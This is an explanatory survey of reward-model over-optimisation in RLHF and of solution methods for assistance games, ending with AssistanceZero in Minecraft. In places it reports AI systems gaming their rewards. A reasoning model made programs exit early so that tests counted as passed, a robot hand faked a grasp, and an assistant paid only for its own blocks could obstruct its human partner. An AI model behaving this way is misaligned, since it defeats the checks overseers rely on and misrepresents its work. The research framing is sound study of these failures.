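Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises the best gold score from 0.90 to 1.55. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more policy training before the gold score peaks.

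More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

The policy and the algorithm seemed to matter less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. PPO moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy's score, the two methods looked more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak. If the reward model is the main cause of over-optimisation, replacing PPO with a simpler algorithm won't eliminate it.

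### How far more comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement over the original policy can't exceed

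σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. Even perfect knowledge of those 2M would only let the policy pick the best relevant one, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by just 37%.

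Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. A curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favor either. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. Developers who collect ten times as many labels should therefore let the policy drift only slightly further than before.

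### When an accurate reward model teaches badly

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. But policy gradients also depend on how far apart the scores are. If the scores in the earlier example were 10.01 and 10 instead of 11 and 10, the ranking would be the same, but the true gradient would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025. Rescaling all the scores would fix this, but it wouldn't fix a reward model with large gaps between responses the policy almost never writes and tiny gaps between the ones it does write.

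In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound depends on the reward variance, which measures how widely the reward model's scores spread over the policy's own responses. It scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to learn from if it gives those responses nearly equal scores.

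They checked this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, treating an existing reward model as the true reward. They compared seven rewards on the same overall scale: five learned reward models, the true reward, and an altered version of the true reward with the same rankings but smaller gaps. The table shows four of them.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
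|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The altered reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward worked better than the true one. Across the seven rewards, the improvement in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

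The negative correlation arises partly because the altered reward was included, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs with learned rewards, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given quality with less drift from the original policy. Reward variance seems to determine how quickly a policy learns, and accuracy seems to limit how far it can safely be trained.

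Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues found this in practice when they trained several policies against four public reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with benchmark scores. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling.

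PPO was much less predictable. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows some of the results, but its last two columns can't be compared because they come from different sets of tasks.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
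| Built on Tülu 3 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tülu 3 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Reward models built on Tülu 3 and trained on similar prompts gave nearly the same result after PPO, even though their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also did best in best-of-16 sampling, but it barely improved the policy in PPO. It was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu 3 but was trained differently afterward. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

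These results limit how freely developers can swap reward models. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward models worked for policies of several sizes, but the reward models and policies all belonged to the GPT-3 family. Older benchmarks can also be a poor guide to choosing a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with results after RLHF.

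### Remedies that keep the two stages

The oldest remedy is to limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty changed how far the policy drifted but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It therefore had the same effect as stopping early, although they warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings. Stopping early still helps, but developers without a gold model have to guess when to stop.

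Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. If three reward models give one response 1.0, 1.2 and 3.8, and another 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, the first response's scores are less trustworthy because they vary more. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores.

| Rule | First response | Second response |
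|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The mean ranks the first response higher because of a single score that may well be wrong, while the other two rules rank the second higher. None of the three rules helps if all the reward models make the same mistake, which is likely when they learn from the same data. Ensembles also take extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from a single reward model.

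SignCert-PO, the 2026 method from Ono and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with unreliable advantages, also needs only one reward model. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights. For each response, the method computes the smallest change to those weights that would flip the sign of the advantage A:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the response's features and h̄ is the average over the group of responses to the same prompt. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to allow for. Suppose ε is 0.02 and two responses each have features at a distance of 10 from the average. An advantage of 0.5 gives Δ = 0.05 and a multiplier of 0.6. An advantage of 0.1 gives Δ = 0.01 and a multiplier of −1, which reverses the update.

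Ono and colleagues compared the remedies on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a gold model rated each policy's response above a human-written one. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
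| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, no remedy | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, reinforcement learning without a remedy left both policies worse than before. SignCert-PO did best in three of these four columns and added almost no time per step. In the fourth, summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it made no real difference and BSPO did much better. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward models, to keep the total size similar. This may have hurt the ensemble, though larger reward models didn't fix its poor results on Pythia 1B. The researchers also used the gold model to choose each method's settings, which developers couldn't do in practice.

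In the same experiments, the reward model became less accurate as the policy drifted. Its accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, under Dr. GRPO, but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very small.

Developers can also collect new labels and retrain the reward model in rounds. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then adds βd log k to the gold score. In the worked example, two rounds instead of one would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 0.90 to about 1.52.

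*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used a gold model to test retraining the reward model over several rounds. It found that over-optimisation decreased with each round but never disappeared, and that the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimisation.

### Verifiers can be exploited too

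Replacing the reward model with a verifier removes errors that come from extrapolating human comparisons, but a verifier checks only what its developers thought to check. A program that compares final answers gives full reward to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and a set of tests does the same for code that passes for the wrong reason. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that had learned during training on coding tasks to make programs exit before all the tests had run, which the grader counted as success.

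Pan and colleagues treat reward hacking as a pervasive problem for both learned rewards and fixed rules, arising from the gap between the reward and the quality of the reasoning. But verifiers have an advantage once someone discovers the exploit, because developers can often fix a faulty test without collecting new labels.

### Is separation to blame?

DPO merges the stages but still over-optimises, which suggests that separating them isn't the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. This is strong evidence that a policy can over-optimise without a separate reward model.

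The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived also doesn't come from the separation. Their proof lets the policy use the comparisons in any way, with or without a reward model, so a joint method with the same data could do no better. However, the proof assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about their quality. It doesn't cover systems that use earlier answers to decide what to ask next, as online labelling and an assistant in an assistance game can.

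The 2017 experiments suggest that freezing the reward model matters more than separating it from the policy. The successful agents and the ones that failed on Pong had the same two separate networks and the same number of perfect labels, but the labels were collected at different times. Separation makes freezing possible, and developers have a reason to freeze because working on one stage at a time is convenient, but they can still update the reward model while keeping the stages separate.

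In its simplest form, separation has one drawback of its own, because a single score contains no information about how reliable it is. PPO treats a response that scores 2 because people preferred many others like it the same as one that scores 2 because the reward model extrapolated far beyond its training data. A policy that tracked its own uncertainty about the goal could be more cautious with the second response, or ask a question. Ensembles and SignCert-PO recover part of this benefit by using more than the score, so developers can reduce the problem without merging the stages, although the interface between them becomes more complex.

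Some errors come from the labels, because people sometimes approve of things that only look right. In one early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Gao and colleagues' experiments exclude such errors because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Supporters of assistance games argue that their approach removes the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants rather than what they approve of. But the assistant still has to infer what the person wants from their behaviour, using a model of how people behave. If that model is wrong, the assistant can become confident in the wrong goal, much as a faulty reward model can mislead a policy.

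## Why assistance games needed their own solution methods

An assistant in an assistance game must track how likely each goal is, choose actions that may reveal the goal as well as serve it, and predict how the person will respond. Before 2025, researchers mostly adapted planning algorithms to meet these demands. But one early project trained a good assistant with ordinary PPO, which suggests special methods weren't strictly necessary.

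### When waiting beats acting

Suppose a person is making either soup or a sandwich, and a kitchen robot assigns each a 50% probability. The robot can start on soup, start on a sandwich, or wait one step and watch. It gets 10 points for starting on the right dish, gets 0 for starting on the wrong one, and loses 1 for waiting. While the robot waits, the person takes out tomatoes or bread, and 90% of the time the ingredient matches the dish.

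A robot that acts at once is right half the time and earns 5 on average. If it waits and sees bread, the probability of a sandwich rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Starting on the sandwich then earns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average, so waiting is better.

If the robot already knew the dish, waiting would lower its reward from 10 to 9. A robot that treated its best guess as certain would therefore never wait. The value of waiting also depends on the human model. If the ingredient matches the dish with probability q, waiting earns 10q − 1 on average, which beats 5 only when q is above 0.6. A robot that assumed q was 0.9 when the person was really choosing at random would wait and earn 4 on average.

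Longer tasks are much harder to plan because a plan has to cover everything the person might do. If the robot chooses among three actions and receives one of two possible observations at each step, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. RLHF avoids this growth because each episode ends after one response.

### Turning two players into one

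The person in this example follows a fixed pattern. In a full assistance game, the person also plans, and their best action depends on what the robot will conclude from it. Problems where several agents each have private information are extremely hard to solve in general, and the running time of general-purpose algorithms for them grows doubly exponentially.

The POMDP reduction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids the worst of this because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "take out tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich". The human takes the action that the rule assigns to the true θ. Because the coordinator knows the rule, the human's action is evidence about θ. The coordinator is now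 the only decision-maker and θ is the only hidden quantity, so the coordinator's belief about θ captures everything useful in the history.

The drawback is the number of possible rules. If the human has four actions (adding one of three ingredients, or doing nothing) and there are two recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules. Combined with the robot's four actions, this gives the coordinator 64 options at every step. With ten recipes, it has about 4.2 million. POMDP algorithms scale badly with the number of options, so the reduction alone made only very small games solvable.

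The reduction also assumes that someone can program both players to follow a joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this is infeasible with real people, though they thought the solutions might help train people to be better teachers.

### Why acting as if alone can be a mistake

One way to split an assistance game into stages is to watch a person do a task, infer the reward from their behaviour, and then maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) performs the inference, usually by assuming that the person acts more or less optimally and ignores the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that using IRL can make this assumption false, because in some games the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL differs from what they would do alone.

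The earlier office-supplies game shows how large the difference can be. Two paperclips from the human, followed by 90 from the robot, are worth 92θ. One paperclip and one staple, followed by 50 of each, are worth 51. The human should therefore make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55, and two staples only if it is below about 0.45. In between, making one of each is best. For a person working alone, one of each is as good as the alternatives only if θ is exactly 0.5.

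The researchers also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, followed by the robot navigating by itself. They drew 500 random reward functions and compared expert demonstrations with ones planned to teach the robot. The teaching demonstrations led to better estimates of the reward and better navigation. An expert heads straight for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid.

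These results show why the stages are hard to separate in an assistance game. In RLHF, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a labeller's choice from two scores, whichever algorithm later trains the policy. In an assistance game, the meaning of a person's action depends on how they expect the robot to react, so developers can't finish modelling the person before they know the robot's policy. They can avoid the problem by assuming a fixed human policy, but then the model ignores how people adapt.

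### How hard it is to help with a hidden goal

Even with a fixed human policy, finding the best assistant can be very hard. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, studied problems in which the assistant sees everything except the person's goal, which never changes. They proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself is deterministic. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, which computer scientists generally believe take exponential time. General POMDPs are in the same class, so hiding only the goal doesn't make the worst case easier.

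Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, prove that solving assistance problems is PSPACE-hard by turning a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle has a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. The person and the assistant take turns setting the variables, and the person chooses at random. The person's hidden goal is one of the conditions, and the assistant earns 1 if that condition ends up true. Because the assistant can't tell which condition is the goal, it can guarantee the reward only by making all of them true whatever the person does. Deciding whether this is possible is a known PSPACE-complete problem.

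The people in this construction reveal almost nothing about their goals until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological compared with realistic ones, so the theorem is only weak evidence that everyday assistance is hard. It does show that no algorithm can solve every hidden-goal problem efficiently, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong.

Fern and Tadepalli also found a large class of problems where a simple method does nearly as well as possible. In one example, an assistant opens doors for someone crossing a grid of rooms. If it opens the wrong door, the person opens another one and loses nothing. Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete for this class, but the assistant can choose the door that suits the most probable set of remaining goals. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so the assistant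 makes at most 3 mistakes with 8 equally likely goals, and at most 9 with 1,000.

This rule never plans ahead or gives up immediate reward to gain information. It works because wrong guesses are harmless and the person keeps revealing the goal by moving. The kitchen robot couldn't rely on it, because starting the wrong dish does harm.

For more general problems, Fern and colleagues combined estimates of the goal with similar shortcuts and limited search. They avoided full POMDP solvers partly because the assistant kept learning about its user, and each update would have created a new problem to solve. Their assistants were not optimal, but they substantially reduced people's effort in two game-like environments and saved effort in finding folders on a computer.

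### Faster planners for small games

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid searching through all the coordinator's rules. A POMDP planner works backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it already has candidate plans for what the robot will do next. Because the human knows θ and can see the state, the planner can directly calculate the human's best action for each plan.

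Write s for the state together with θ, and suppose the robot takes action aᴿ now and then follows a plan that depends on the human's action aᴴ. The value of aᴴ to the human is

Q(s, aᴴ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V(s′; aᴴ)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, T is the probability of each, and V is the value of the robot's plan after aᴴ. The value of the whole plan is then

V(s) = R(s) + γ max Q(s, aᴴ)

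with the maximum taken over the human's actions. The planner now searches only over the robot's actions. With four human actions and ten recipes, this cuts the number of options from 4.2 million to 4. The formula can also handle people who make mistakes, by replacing the maximum with an average over the actions they might take.

The researchers tested this on a cooking game in which a human and a robot each add one ingredient or nothing at every step. Both earn a reward of 1 if they make the recipe the human wants. The table gives the time needed to find the optimal policy with two ingredients.

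| Possible recipes | Standard planner | Modified planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified planner was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With three ingredients, it took five seconds, while the standard planner hadn't finished after two hours. The same idea improved approximate tree search, which estimates the value of plans from random simulations. With 30,000 simulations, only the modified version solved games with six or seven ingredients and two recipes. One of the games had about 10 billion states, but the robot had to distinguish between only a handful of goals.

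Some of the solutions relied on subtle signals. In one game, a person wants either soup or a sandwich. Both need bread and meat, but only soup needs tomatoes. A person who wants soup adds tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing, because adding bread or meat might confuse the robot. The robot can infer from this inaction that the person doesn't want soup.

The assistance-game solution works only if people send the signals the robot expects. In a game with four recipes, human-robot pairs made the right one more than 90% of the time when the simulated human followed the assistance-game solution. When the human acted as if alone, the pairs succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if the human also made mistakes. Dhruv Malik and colleagues found some signs in a small pilot study that real people teach robots this way, but they described this evidence as very preliminary.

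### Advising people with unknown biases

People may also have biases the assistant doesn't know about. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant that infers a person's biases and goals together and gives advice the person can reject. It uses a tree search that samples a possible goal and set of biases from its current beliefs before each simulation. Some advice is useful partly because people with different goals or biases would react to it differently, so the reaction helps the assistant infer which ones a person has.

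The method was tested on simulated users who were either planning a day trip from 100 possible sights or managing an inventory of three products. In the inventory task, the user might be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. The table shows the average total reward.

| Method | Reward in the inventory task |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 123.7 |
| Watch the user, infer the goal and biases, then take over | 165.6 |
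| Act for the user, but sometimes hand back control to learn more | 163.1 |
| Give advice throughout | 185.5 |
| Take over with full knowledge of the goal | 187.6 |

This is a rare direct comparison between separate and joint methods. The method that watches first and then takes over has two stages, much like RLHF. Giving advice did much better, but much of that gain may come from letting the user reject bad suggestions, so it is weak evidence about the effect of merging the stages. The method that hands back control also learns and acts at the same time, and it did no better than the two-stage one. De Peuter and Kaski included the hand-back method to represent earlier work on assistance games.

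The day trips had far more possible states than the cooking games, so the number of states wasn't always the obstacle. But the experiments used simulated users, and the assistant knew the general form of their decision-making. The researchers didn't test what happens when the assistant is wrong about how users make decisions.

These planners for assistance games built on standard tools. Dhruv Malik and colleagues changed one calculation in existing POMDP algorithms, and De Peuter and Kaski extended an existing tree search. RLHF's developers adapted PPO to text in a similar way, but the planning tools scaled much less well. As late as 2025, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings.

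### An assistant trained with ordinary PPO

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) took a different approach to a problem with even more hidden information, in which the human doesn't know the reward function and has to discover it by trial and error. Each of four options, called arms, gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. In each of 50 rounds, the human suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or another one. Only the human then sees the reward.

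The robot has to infer both which arm is best and what the human has learned. A conventional planner would track a belief about the arms and the human's internal state. Chan and colleagues considered this too demanding, and tree search too slow for the many simulations they wanted to run. Instead, they used PPO to train a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries information from one round to the next. The network received only the last arm pulled and the human's latest suggestion, so it had to learn what to remember.

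The robot never sees the payoffs, but PPO can still use them during training. The simulator itself draws the arms' probabilities at random, so it can calculate the reward for every action. PPO therefore needs no changes to handle the hidden goal. The interface is the same simple one that RLHF uses, with a simulated human in place of a reward model. Training took 100 rounds of PPO with 5,000 simulated games each.

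The researchers trained a separate assistant for each of five learning strategies, and another for a human who already knows the best arm but occasionally makes a mistake. The table shows how much each assistant changed the average total payoff over 50 rounds.

| How the human learns | Assistant trained for this strategy | Assistant trained for a human who knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
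| Keeps an arm after a win and switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

PPO improved the results of all four weaker learners. The human who switches after every loss gained the most. This strategy is poor for someone working alone, but it reveals every payoff to the robot. With assistance, this human's average shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm was 3.5, close to the best unassisted learner's 3.2.

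The robot could have matched the near-optimal human by copying every suggestion, so the loss of 0.71 must come from imperfect training with PPO. The team also ran a standard POMDP solver for hours on some of the project's environments and confirmed that the policies PPO had found there were optimal.

In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm or lets the human choose. The trained robot first tried different arms so that the human could learn about them, then let the human choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm the human seemed to prefer. Trained with PPO, the robot learned to gather information before acting on it, without an explicit belief about the goal.

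This is strong evidence that standard policy-gradient methods can work on assistance games, but weaker evidence that they would work on large ones, because this game has only four arms and nothing carries over between rounds except what the players have learned. The right-hand column also shows that a good algorithm can't make up for a bad model of the human. An assistant trained for the wrong kind of person often did worse than no assistant at all, and nobody knew which simple strategy, if any, real people would follow.

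### Guarantees for repeated games

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1.

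Finding the best fixed pair of policies is hard because there are so many pairs, about 30 billion with 10 possible preferences and five actions for each player. The algorithms exploit diminishing returns. An assistant's policy lists one response for each human action, and the human picks the entry that best suits the current preference. The more good entries the list already has, the less a new one adds. Efficient methods for problems with this property can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

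The researchers measure performance by the regret after T rounds:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned)

Their algorithms keep total regret over T rounds to roughly T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce changes of policy, the bound improves to roughly √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 0.1 and 0.01 per round, ignoring the same factors.

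They also proved that no efficient algorithm with similarly low regret can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best policy pair's reward, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not. "Provably optimal" therefore means optimal among efficient algorithms in the worst case. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the long-run guarantee is about 0.57.

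The assistant's side is surprisingly modular. It can run any algorithm from a broad class of standard online-learning methods, and needs to know only its available actions and the rewards it receives. The human's side is much more demanding. The human has to run an algorithm that optimises both players' policies and change policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up, which few people would do in practice.

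The setting also leaves out much of what makes assistance difficult. The assistant sees the reward after every round, so it can learn by trial and error without identifying θ. Each round is separate, so the assistant never has to plan a long task around a goal it is still inferring. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions with a fixed preference as future work. Their results therefore don't show how to build an assistant for a task like cooking a meal.

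### Two explanations other than modularity

Researchers who have worked on assistance games say one main reason the approach saw so little use is that the games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, developers had settled on training a policy against a reward model, which needs neither a human acting alongside the AI nor an explicit account of uncertainty about people's preferences.

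The evidence on planners supports this explanation, but it doesn't isolate the lack of modularity as the cause. Chan and colleagues could already use unmodified PPO in their bandit experiments, but they still had no realistic model of a person.

The other explanation is that assistance games are a poor fit for deep learning. Their safety benefits come from an assistant that stays uncertain about what people want and learns from their behaviour. Designers can build that reasoning into an explicit planner. With deep learning, they train a network until it behaves well on the training examples. Many different networks could pass that test, but only some would reason about people's goals in the intended way, and designers don't know how to make sure they get one of those. This objection would still apply if PPO solved every assistance game it was given, because a high reward in training doesn't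 show how the network will reason in a new situation.

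## AssistanceZero: PPO compared with a purpose-built planner

Chan and colleagues showed that PPO could train a good assistant for a four-armed bandit game. Laidlaw and colleagues tried PPO on a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the resulting assistant barely helped. They then built a planner called AssistanceZero, which did much better. This is the most direct comparison so far between a standard policy-gradient algorithm and a purpose-built one on a large assistance game. But other researchers have trained language models on similar games with ordinary PPO and GRPO, so PPO's failure may be specific to this game.

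### Building a house the assistant can't see

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. Only the person can see the target house. At each step, each player can place a block, break one, move or do nothing. Placing a block means choosing a type and a location, so there are more than 20,000 possible actions, but usually only a small subset is valid. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

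The shared reward is 1 for each correct placement or removal and -1 for each wrong one, whichever player makes it. The target houses come from a collection that people built for an earlier study, and the researchers tested their assistants on houses left out of training. Houses have a regular structure, so an assistant can infer a lot from a few blocks. It can dig out a foundation knowing very little about the rest of the house, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

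### What happened with PPO

Laidlaw and colleagues first used a fixed human model that imitates recorded players, which turns the game into a POMDP that PPO can train on. They then tried a series of cumulative changes to PPO, which the table shows alongside AssistanceZero.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's place and break actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
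| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO with a recurrent network | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without recurrence | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra loss for choosing the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

An assistant should need the memory of a recurrent network to infer the goal, but PPO did slightly better without that memory, so the recurrent version had probably never learned to use the history.

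Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes the noise from the human's actions, but it can also give the assistant a reason to obstruct the human. Under the shared reward, a block is worth the same whoever places it. If the assistant earns nothing for the human's blocks, it may do better by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that using this reward could be dangerous and no longer solves the assistance game. They used it because PPO otherwise tended to move around, do nothing or repeatedly place and break the same block.

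The difficulty for PPO was the hidden goal, not the building itself. When the researchers used PPO to train a builder that could see the target, the builder completed 96% of the house within five minutes.

Suppose the person's actions so far imply a 60% chance that a stone block belongs in an empty spot and a 40% chance that the spot should stay empty. Placing the block earns an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it is a good move. But each placement gives PPO a reward of either +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.98, so it would take about 24 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the average. The rewards from the human's actions and from later steps add more noise. Early in training, the assistant also can't predict what the house looks like, so most of its placements are wrong and it learns to build almost nothing.

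Laidlaw and colleagues believe that PPO fails because it has to learn at once, from this noisy signal, how to predict the goal and how to act on the prediction. One of their own results complicates this diagnosis, because when they added a loss that directly trains PPO's network to predict the house, the best variant's share of the house fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Training the network to predict the goal evidently wasn't enough, since the policy still had to learn from noisy rewards how to act on the prediction.

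### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the algorithm that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search simulates possible moves, so it has to know what each move leads to and what reward it brings. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden goal θ. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. Its network reads the history h and has four outputs, called heads:

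- the **policy head** gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions;
- the **value head** predicts the future reward;
- the **goal head** predicts the target house;
- the **human-action head** predicts what the person will do next.

For each of the 1,100 locations, the goal head gives a probability to each of the ten block types. This takes 11,000 numbers, whereas giving a probability to every possible house would take 10⁴⁰⁰. The separate probabilities can't represent that two walls are probably made of the same material when that material is unknown. But each action affects one location, so they are enough to calculate the action's expected reward.

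Each simulation in the search has four steps:

1. Starting from the current history, choose the assistant's action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the action, π is the policy head's probability, the two Ns count earlier visits to the history and to the action, and c sets how much to explore.
2. Sample the person's action from the human-action head and use the game's rules to compute the next state.
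3. Calculate the expected reward from the goal head's probabilities.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a history it hasn't visited, then use the value head to estimate the remaining reward and update the averages along the path.

In the stone block example, the search uses the expected reward of 0.2 instead of averaging over rewards of +1 and −1. The network also updates its prediction of the house after each simulated human action, so the search can find that waiting for more information leads to a higher reward, as in the kitchen robot example.

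During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations before each action. The network then learns from the resulting rollouts by minimising the average over time steps of

L = λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − return)² − λ₃ log p(θ) + λ₄ KL(p(θ) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p(aᴴ)

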